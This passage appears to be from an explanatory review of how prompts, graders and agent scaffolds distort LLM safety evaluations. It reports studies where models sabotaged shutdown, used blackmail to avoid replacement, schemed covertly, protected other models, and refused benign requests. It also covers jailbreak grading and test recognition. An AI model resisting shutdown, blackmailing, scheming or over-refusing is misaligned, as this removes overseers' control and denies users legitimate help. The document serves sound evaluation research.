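Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity in the earlier literature. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a judge model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between templates. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models always come in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

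On a set of competition maths problems, the two methods gave nearly identical correlations of about 0.96. The conventional rule for that test already treated equivalent expressions, such as the same fraction written in two ways, as the same answer. So a carefully written rule can be as stable as a judge.

On multiple-choice tests, however, switching methods changed how the model answered as well as how it was graded. The conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, whereas the judge read an answer the model had written. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on the same probability method, so the criticism does apply to their headline figures.

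A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. They judged the 12 answers to be all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of a set of difficult science questions. The other questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and most of these differences evidently cancelled out in the score. This may not matter much for a capability ranking, but a safety evaluator may be looking for exactly the kind of item that gets a safe response under eleven templates and an unsafe one under the twelfth.

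More recent models are less sensitive to paraphrase in some cases, but edits can still lower their scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests, grouped the alterations by type and recorded the largest fall in each group. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 pp, while typos and other damage to words lowered it by 6.5 pp. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 pp respectively. Both models are now at least a generation old. The largest fall in a group overstates the typical one, and some of the variation is probably noise because each test ran only once. Reasoning before answering helped Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss under the most damaging edits to words from 2.8 to 2.4 pp.

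Researchers have proposed several ways to report this kind of variation. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives the worst and best accuracy across checked rewordings alongside the usual score. Sakai and colleagues divide a model's average score by one plus its standard deviation across templates, so a model with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets 0.73. The range from worst to best is easier to interpret, but it tends to widen as the evaluator adds rewordings, so two ranges are comparable only if they come from the same set of rewordings.

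### System prompts and refusals

In a safety test, a prompt can raise the safe rate just by making the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate this from a real improvement with *signal detection theory*, a method that psychologists use to study perception and memory. It starts from two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. From these it calculates

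d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The researchers wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity and in several wordings, and tested 13 models. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed helpful answers, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on d′ were small and differed between models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A test that contained only unsafe requests would show an improvement, even though the model had become no better at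 telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Adding a rule about what to do in uncertain cases also lowered c, from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36, and left d′ almost unchanged.

This pattern is well supported for the ten open-weight models, which each received 850 requests. The evidence on frontier models is thin. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human rater agreed with the automatic labels on 69% of a sample of their responses.

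Some models respond to a system prompt far more than others. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 36 questions about protein design to five models under several system prompts, with five attempts at each question. The questions ranged from benign ones to ones with possible harmful uses. The refusal rates under three of the prompts were:

| Model | No system prompt | "The user is a credentialed researcher" | "When in doubt, refuse" |
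|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 87% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15% | 4% | 31% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Pro is 81 percentage points without a system prompt and disappears under the restrictive one. Anyone who compared the two models under a single system prompt would have missed this very large interaction.

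The two Claude models' refusal rates look stable across prompts, but this may be weak evidence about their weights. Anthropic's service returned most of their refusals already marked as filtered content, and Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter acts before the model does. Both models also refused every question in the two riskier categories under every prompt, which left little room for their overall refusal rates to change. On the benign questions, Sonnet's refusals rose from 42% to 62% when the prompt vouched for the user, the opposite of what the prompt's wording would suggest.

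Changing only the prompt can also change how accurately a judge model scores the outputs, as happened in a safety test of DeepSeek R1. In a first analysis, R1 appeared to refuse 93% of the time without a system prompt and only 77% when told to refuse if in doubt. But one of the three judge models had been labelling long technical answers as "non-responsive", and the analysis counted that label as a refusal. R1 wrote its longest reasoning without a system prompt, so the judge made this error most often there. With the label no longer counted as a refusal, the rates were 15% without a system prompt and 31% with the instruction, which had increased refusals as expected.

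The wording of the harmful requests also affects the score. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family complied with an average of 25% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 19% with one. Those averages cover many rewritten versions of the requests, and compliance differed more between versions than it did with and without the system prompt. Without the system prompt, the model complied with 16% of requests in French, 35% in Tamil and 59% of those framed as a logical argument. A team that adds languages or styles to its test between two releases could easily change its safe rate by several points, even if the model stays the same.

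Paraphrasing a harmless request can also make a model refuse it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a test that uses five close paraphrases of each harmless request to find cases where a model accepts one wording and refuses another.

### Editing a staged scenario

Tests of misbehaviour in agents often place the model in a detailed scenario. The prompt sets out the model's job, its goal, who is watching and perhaps a plan to replace it. Researchers can run an *ablation*, in which they remove or change one element and see whether the behaviour continues.

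The best-known dispute of this kind concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a task and warned them that the machine might shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Palisade then told the models to allow it and said this instruction took "priority over literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and the resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. The 4 pp rise could well be noise, but it matters that the rate did not fall.

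Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The model's reasoning showed that it resisted shutdown because it regarded finishing the task as its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. Conflicting instructions therefore explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour well but not Grok 4's, unless something in the stricter prompt was still unclear to that model. Palisade likewise accepts ambiguity as a possible factor but not as the whole explanation.

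Results from other scenarios are similarly mixed. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes simple tests in which models always complied with shutdown when the prompt contained no conflicting goals. The essay also recounts Anthropic's experiments on agentic misalignment, in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down or replaced. Some did so when the threat of replacement was the only motive, and explicit safety instructions did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

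Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports two more results that seem to conflict. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that sabotage fell to almost nothing when they removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, yet saw Gemini 3 Flash disable a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI model. Both results could be right because the teams used different scenarios, and emphasis on the goal may be necessary for such behavior in one scenario but not in another.

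*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the elements more systematically. Its 400 scenarios each give an agent an ordinary task and some opportunity for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a goal that its users did not intend. The researchers could switch four elements on or off: an explicit long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, and a notice about monitoring. A judge model then read each run.

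With all of these factors off, the judge found scheming in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, and an explicit long-term goal alone raised the rates to between 74% and 81%. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised the rate from 71% to 98% for OpenAI's o1, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling models that somebody was monitoring their actions seemed to increase scheming by about 5 percentage points in the three closed models. With roughly 400 runs per condition, each of those increases is a little under 2 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so the finding is suggestive at best.

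The effect of the goal is far too large to be chance, but part of it follows from the definition of scheming. A run counts as scheming if the agent pursues an objective beyond its immediate task and does so covertly. When the prompt assigns such an objective, an agent that follows the prompt already meets the first condition. The experiment's additional finding is that agents often pursued the objective covertly.

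The rates of 22% to 32% with everything off may also include false alarms. Ruan and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 250 runs and report 83% accuracy, 83% precision and 100% recall. Those figures fit together only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, so the check gives no evidence that the judge can recognise an innocent run. The researchers had also kept only scenarios in which at least one model appeared to scheme when given a goal and a light hint, so the rates can't show how often agents scheme in general.

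### When the model recognises a test

An edit can also change behaviour by making a scenario look more or less like a test. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or worse because it thinks the files and people in the scenario are not real and nobody can get hurt.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at UK AISI, distinguishes *simulation awareness*, a model's recognition that its environment is simulated, from *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that the purpose is to test alignment. Simulation awareness could make misbehaviour look more common than it would be in real use, while evaluation awareness could make it look rarer. In a majority of their runs, most of the models investigated considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Many runs contained both statements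 that the services were real and statements that they were simulated, which makes it hard to sort runs by whether the model took the scenario for real.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of evaluation awareness. *Unprompted* awareness is how often a model mentions being tested when nobody has raised the subject. *Prompted* awareness is how well it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. A model can be good at telling them apart and still never mention a test unprompted, so the absence of such mentions is weak evidence that the model believed the scenario was real. Ruan and colleagues saw no sign of evaluation awareness in their models' reasoning, but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

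Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none of the runs where it does. Under the original wording, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so it misbehaves in 40% of all runs. A new wording sounds more artificial, so the model suspects a test in 80% of runs and misbehaves in only 10%. The rate falls only because the model suspects a test more often, since it still misbehaves in half of the runs where it doesn't suspect one.

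An evaluator can look for this by reporting misbehaviour separately for runs with and without signs of recognition. The split isn't a controlled comparison, because a model that reasons at greater length may be more likely both to mention a test and to notice that an action is wrong. It is better to measure how each edit affects both recognition and behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (2026) does this for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. It varies factors such as goal conflict, oversight and threats to the AI, and estimates how much each changes the odds that a model mentions being tested.

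### Was the tendency real?

When a small edit cuts a high rate of misbehaviour to almost zero, the original result may have been an artefact of the prompt, or the tendency may be real but appear only under certain conditions.

The evidence that a result is an artefact is strongest when an edit that should not matter changes it. If the rate falls sharply under a paraphrase with the same meaning, or after a repair to the grader as with DeepSeek R1, the original figure was weak evidence of how the model behaves in the situation the test was supposed to represent. Writing several versions of each condition helps to identify such cases. If every version with a goal conflict produces misbehaviour and no version without one does, the conflict is probably the cause. If the rate varies widely among versions of the same condition, the evaluator has found sensitivity to wording and little else.

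The shutdown experiments are harder to classify because the edit changed what the model had been told to do. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority removes an ambiguity, but it also directly orders the model not to resist. A model that was only confused would stop resisting, but so would one that has some tendency to preserve itself but obeys clear orders. The simple tests without a goal conflict are more informative. If models always comply in those tests, they were probably protecting the task, not themselves, when they resisted in the others. Researchers could also train a goal into a model, instead of writing it in the prompt, and see whether the model resists shutdown without any conflicting instruction.

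Even if the artefact reading is right about the motive, the behaviour can still do harm, because an agent that disables a safeguard to finish its work has still disabled it. Almost every deployed agent has a task, and people often write ambiguous instructions. But the 40% or 90% from a staged scenario is not an estimate of how often this happens in use, which depends on how common the triggering conditions are. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind's researchers noted that businesses' prompts almost never contain the emphatic language about goals that the tests use. Yet if one agent task in 10,000 contained such language and the model misbehaved in 40% of those, 100 million tasks would still produce 4,000 incidents.

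An evaluator can compare two releases without knowing why the models resist shutdown. Suppose a company clarifies its shutdown prompt between releases and the resistance rate falls from 40% to 0%. If the old model also scores 0% with the clearer prompt in a bridging run, the change in wording is enough to explain the fall. But the company can't use the clearer prompt to detect any improvement, because the old model already scores 0% on it, so it should keep the ambiguous version in the test as well.

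## Experiments that change only the grader

Researchers can test a change to the grader by regrading saved transcripts. The model's outputs stay the same, so the whole difference between the old and new scores comes from the grader. Testing a change to the prompt requires running the model again, so part of any difference may be chance variation in its outputs.

Rescoring saved transcripts with a new grader isolates the grader's effect only if the old grader did not influence the transcripts. Some attack tests use the grader while they run, for instance to stop once an attempt succeeds, so a different grader would have led to different transcripts. Judge models can also label the same response differently from one run to the next, so it helps to run the old grader twice on the same transcripts and measure how much the score changes.

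### How labelling errors move a score

A grader's *detection rate* is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of truly safe responses that it labels unsafe. Together they determine the score:

observed unsafe rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are truly unsafe, and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The observed unsafe rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%. If the evaluator then switches to a grader with the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 8%, the observed rate rises to 12.1% on the same responses. The false-alarm rate affects the result this much because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1.

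If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving the equation for the true rate removes the error:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second grader, this gives (12.1 − 8)/(90 − 8), which is 5% again. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

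In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the test has 500 responses, and people have also labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones for calibration. The standard error is 1.5 pp for the uncorrected 12.1% but 3.6 pp for the corrected 5%. About three quarters of the corrected figure's variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, so labelling 1,000 safe responses instead of 100 would cut its standard error to 2.0 pp. Labelling more unsafe responses would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using the results to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

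### The same responses under different graders

*Jailbreaks* are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Early papers often reported that they worked almost every time. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that these high success rates were partly due to the graders. They collected responses from four models to 17 jailbreaks, had people label 1,361 of the responses for how useful they would be to an attacker, and compared nine automatic graders with the human scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword search for refusals overstated success by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

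"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant. Many responses contained neither a refusal nor anything useful. The StrongREJECT grader therefore gives a refusal zero and scores any other response by how specific and convincing it is. Its average error was 0.01.

Two years later, the choice of grader still makes a large difference. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword rule, but 2.7% according to a judge model with StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of 50 responses from one model, the "success" was just the request translated back into English. The judge was more lenient than a fine-tuned classifier on attacks that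 wrap the request in a fictional story, which scored 37% with the judge and 0% with the classifier. The paper doesn't fully specify which responses each grader received, so some of these differences may come from how the test selected responses.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the wording of the judge's prompt. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the saved answers using 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Models with similar scores sometimes swapped ranks, but DeepSeek V3 always ranked least safe.

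Most of this variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 pp between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 pp. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, which is enough to account for roughly four fifths of the variation in the total. Changing the prompt mostly changed what the judge counted as copying a protected text, so the result is less informative about requests for weapons or malware. Because Zhang had no human labels, the experiment can't show whether 13% or 37% is closer to the truth.

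Changing the definition of harm in a grader's instructions may have little effect on its verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the instructions defined safety in a way that departed from their existing tendencies. An evaluator who rewrites a rubric to match a new policy therefore can't assume that the grader now applies that policy.

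The structure of the grading procedure matters too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders, most of them built on the same judge model, and found large differences in how well they agreed with people. The two best graders, StrongREJECT and JADES, split the decision into smaller questions and then combine the answers.

### When a grader's errors depend on the model

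A shared grader would still allow fair comparisons if its error rates were the same for every model. With the second grader in the example, two models that truly differ by 10 pp would appear to differ by 8.2 pp, because the false alarms cancel. The models would still be ranked in the correct order.

Error rates often depend on how a model writes, though. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite them in other styles. Fresh human labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed what was harmful. Four safety judges coped very differently with the versions written as stories:

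| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | As stories | False alarms: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so the smaller differences mean little. The larger ones could easily lead a company to report a change in safety that didn't happen. Suppose 20% of an assistant's responses are truly harmful in both its spring and autumn releases, but only the autumn release answers in stories. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the observed harmful rate would fall from 35% to 24%, an apparent 11-point improvement due entirely to the change in style.

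A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more vulnerable than the other. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge detects 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the same rates for the second system are 90% and 30%. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

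A judge may also make uneven errors because it is more similar to some models than to others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because judge and model tend to share wrong answers. That result is about factual questions, but a company that grades its new model with one of its older ones has good reason to check whether the same thing happens in safety evaluations.

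Correcting the scores can make a comparison less accurate if the evaluator uses one pair of error rates for both models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new data as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the correction when that assumption fails, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that contained only differences in Qwen's favor.

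This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by that difference, so small errors grew into large ones. Correcting each model separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide, which did reflect the uncertainty. The best method Fiedler tried starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. It got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model with intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates differ between models.

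*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses from four models under five attacks, and found that the judges did little better on average than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

The near-random accuracy applies to hard cases rather than a whole test, because people labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. That left out nearly all the plain refusals, which most judges would have labelled correctly. Even so, the paper's counts imply that people agreed with only about 22% of the flags, although its text gives that percentage for the harmless responses. StrongREJECT had shown almost no average bias in 2024, so the low agreement here suggests that a grader's validation results may not carry over to new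 models and stronger attacks.

### When any success counts

Tests that make several attempts at each request need a rule for combining the labels. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe response. If the test counts a request as a successful attack when any of three attempts produces one, the attack success rate is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. With 100 attempts, the rate is 87%.

The 2% could equally be the grader's false-alarm rate. A model that never produced anything unsafe would then score 5.9% with three attempts and 87% with 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The paper advises evaluators to collect several flagged responses to a request before counting that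 request as a success.

An evaluator can't convert a single-attempt rate into an any-of-three rate without knowing how the risk is spread across requests. The 5.9% assumes that every request carries the same 2% risk and that attempts are independent. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the any-of-three rate is still 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they sampled a model at different temperatures. The average chance of success per attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests acquired a small chance of success.

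Published comparisons sometimes count success differently for different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own attack 392 responses per request and the rival only one. They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model had reported an 88% success rate for the best one, though it used a different judge.

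Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with another set of requests. With a single attempt at each unmodified request, Llama 2's attack success rate was 0% with every grader. After 100 attempts, it was 100% with the keyword rule and 50% with the judge model. They take this as a sign that training had made unsafe answers rare without removing them. That seems right, although some of the 50% may be false alarms.

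Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is reasonable when a real attacker could try again. But increasing the number of attempts from one to three between releases would raise the attack success rate even if the model hadn't changed. If a company made enough attempts the first time and saved the label for each one, it can recalculate its old score under the new rule.

### Evidence from quality ratings

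Much of the detailed research on judge models is about grading answers for quality rather than safety. It shows how judges can fail, but the effects may differ in size when judges grade for safety.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's own majority choice. The majority needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat result with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, and the order of the two answers varied between repeats, which accounts for some of the inconsistency. Answer order can't affect a safety judge that labels one response at a time, and most refusals are easier to label than two similar answers are to rank, but labels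 for borderline responses could still change this often.

Repeating a judge's grading averages out its random variation but not its consistent biases. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded one another on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 tied itself for first place, but the five judges together ranked it last. If each judge had only been stricter or more lenient by a fixed amount, the order would have stayed the same, so the judges must have favoured different models.

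Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the responses at no extra cost. With five judge calls per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel in 51% of simulated tests, compared with 20% for the rotation. The method can't remove a bias that all five judges share. They also tested the method on MindEval, a set of mental-health conversations whose ratings include safety, empathy and clinical quality. The judges agreed more on this set, and four of the five ranked the models in the same order.

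*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares the effects of judge and prompt on 1.07 million quality scores, collected from four judges with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between them explained another 5.6%. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32.

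In Zhang's safety experiment, by contrast, rewording the prompt alone moved scores about as much as rewording it and changing the judge model together. The two results are compatible because Mehrabi and colleagues mostly graded good human-written texts, while Zhang's judge had to decide disputed cases of harm. An evaluator can't infer from either study which component matters more in another test.

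The effect of a rubric can also depend on the judge, the agent and the difficulty of the task. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether agents had called the right software tools in the right order, and used a program to determine the correct verdict. A structured rubric raised one judge's agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 pp on one agent's work. With another pairing of judge and agent, the rubric helped less, and on hard tasks it reduced agreement. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed agreement by at most 0.3 pp.

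### Judges that change without notice

A company's grader can change even when the judge prompt, settings and model name stay the same. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the provider may replace the weights behind the name. Souly and colleagues warned in 2024 that results from hosted judges may not be reproducible for this reason, and released a small version of their grader that evaluators can run on their own hardware.

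Evaluators should request a dated version of a hosted judge where possible. It also helps to keep a fixed set of transcripts with known labels and regrade it with every test. In the earlier example, an update raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 8%. With 300 safe transcripts in the fixed set, the expected number of false alarms would rise from 6 to 24, which is easy to detect. With 50, it would rise from 1 to 4, which could easily be chance.

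If scores on the fixed set drift, old and new evaluation scores are no longer comparable. The evaluator can make them comparable again by regrading the saved spring transcripts with the updated judge.

### Settling a disputed label

Human labels can show which of two graders is more accurate, but only if people check responses the graders marked safe as well as those they flagged. If a grader flags 60 of 1,000 responses, checking those 60 shows how many flags were wrong, but not how many of the other 940 responses are harmful. Estimating that number requires checking a random sample of the 940. Because the grader's error rates vary by model, each model requires its own sample.

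Human labellers also need a definition of "harmful". Souly and colleagues' labellers rated how far a response would help an attacker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. A confident but useless recipe for a poison would get different labels in the two studies, and each label would be correct under that study's definition.

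For some kinds of harm, evaluators can avoid disputes over the grader's judgment by using a *planted string*. For instance, they can put a unique code in a fake customer record and have a program search the agent's outgoing messages for it. A match proves that the agent sent the code, whatever the tone or style of the message. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the record stayed private, because the agent may have encoded it or described it in other words.

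*Executable checks* inspect what happened in the test environment, such as whether a file still exists or an email was sent. They return the same result every time and don't rely on a judge's reading of the transcript. They still depend on someone's definition of the correct outcome, and when Verma and colleagues compared their program with human verdicts on 120 tasks, the two agreed 92.7% of the time. Executable checks also can't grade advice or flattery, where the harm is in the text itself. As in the bank email example, a check that looks only for sent messages misses failed attempts, so an evaluator who wants to detect those has to inspect the tool calls too.

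## Safety tests of the same models inside different working agents

When developers turn a model into a product, they usually put it inside a complete scaffold. The coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), for example, each have their own system prompt, tools, memory and rules about when to stop. An evaluator can keep the model and the test items, swap one complete scaffold for another, and compare how often the two agents do harm. If the difference is larger than chance and the grader is equally accurate on both agents, it must come from the scaffold. But a scaffold has many parts, and the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

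### Four GPT models in five chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models. They tested each model on its own and inside five scaffolds built for scientific research. They made three attempts at each request and counted it as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. With the requests sent as written, the attack success rates were:

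| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but the rise for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, from 1 request to 36, is too large to be chance. The grading is a bigger concern, because all three of the study's judges ran on GPT-5.5 and no chemist checked the answers. But in a separate keyword search, explicit refusals fell from 99% of GPT-5.2's responses to 19% in DrugAgent, so the model clearly behaved differently there.

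DrugAgent's effect on the attack success rate varied greatly between models. It added 70 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and none for GPT-6-Luna. An evaluator who had tested DrugAgent only with GPT-6-Luna would have concluded that it was harmless.

Even that zero is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 9% of the time in DrugAgent, compared with 46% on its own. Most of its responses in DrugAgent were neither refusals nor harmful enough for the judges to count them as harmful. If they were failed attempts to answer, a model that is better at chemistry might succeed.

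The study's capability test doesn't support the idea that scaffolds increase harm by making models better at science. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% on its own, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. Attack success stayed at 2% in STELLA but rose to 72% in DrugAgent.

Lee and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which revises each request in response to earlier answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the five scaffolds. The 2% probably understates how vulnerable the bare model was, because a fixed rewording of the same requests succeeded on 26% of them. Measured from 26%, the increase to the highest scaffold rate is still large, but it is 34 percentage points instead of 58. They ran each adaptive search only once, and because the attack adapts, the bare model and the agents did not receive the same text.

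### A harmless twin for every risky task

An agent can avoid doing harm because it is careful or because it fails at the task before reaching the harmful step. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of coding tasks to distinguish these two explanations. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a *capability twin*, which requires similar work without the danger. In one risky task, a user asks the agent to merge a code change although a required check is failing, and the only safe course is to stop. In the twin, the check passes, so an agent that knows how to merge should succeed. Programs inspect files, logs and the finished code to determine whether harm occurred.

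Each agent attempts both tasks four times. A risky task counts toward the safety score only if the agent completed its harmless twin every time, and it is scored unsafe if any of the four risky attempts did harm. This mostly prevents incompetent agents from looking safe. However, an overcautious agent that refuses the harmless twin also fails it, which removes the risky task from its score.

Feng and colleagues tested 11 models in five scaffolds. They left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex, because each of those scaffolds discards part of the other company's reasoning data between steps. The remaining 51 combinations took 86,496 runs. The share of eligible risky tasks on which each agent did harm was:

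| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
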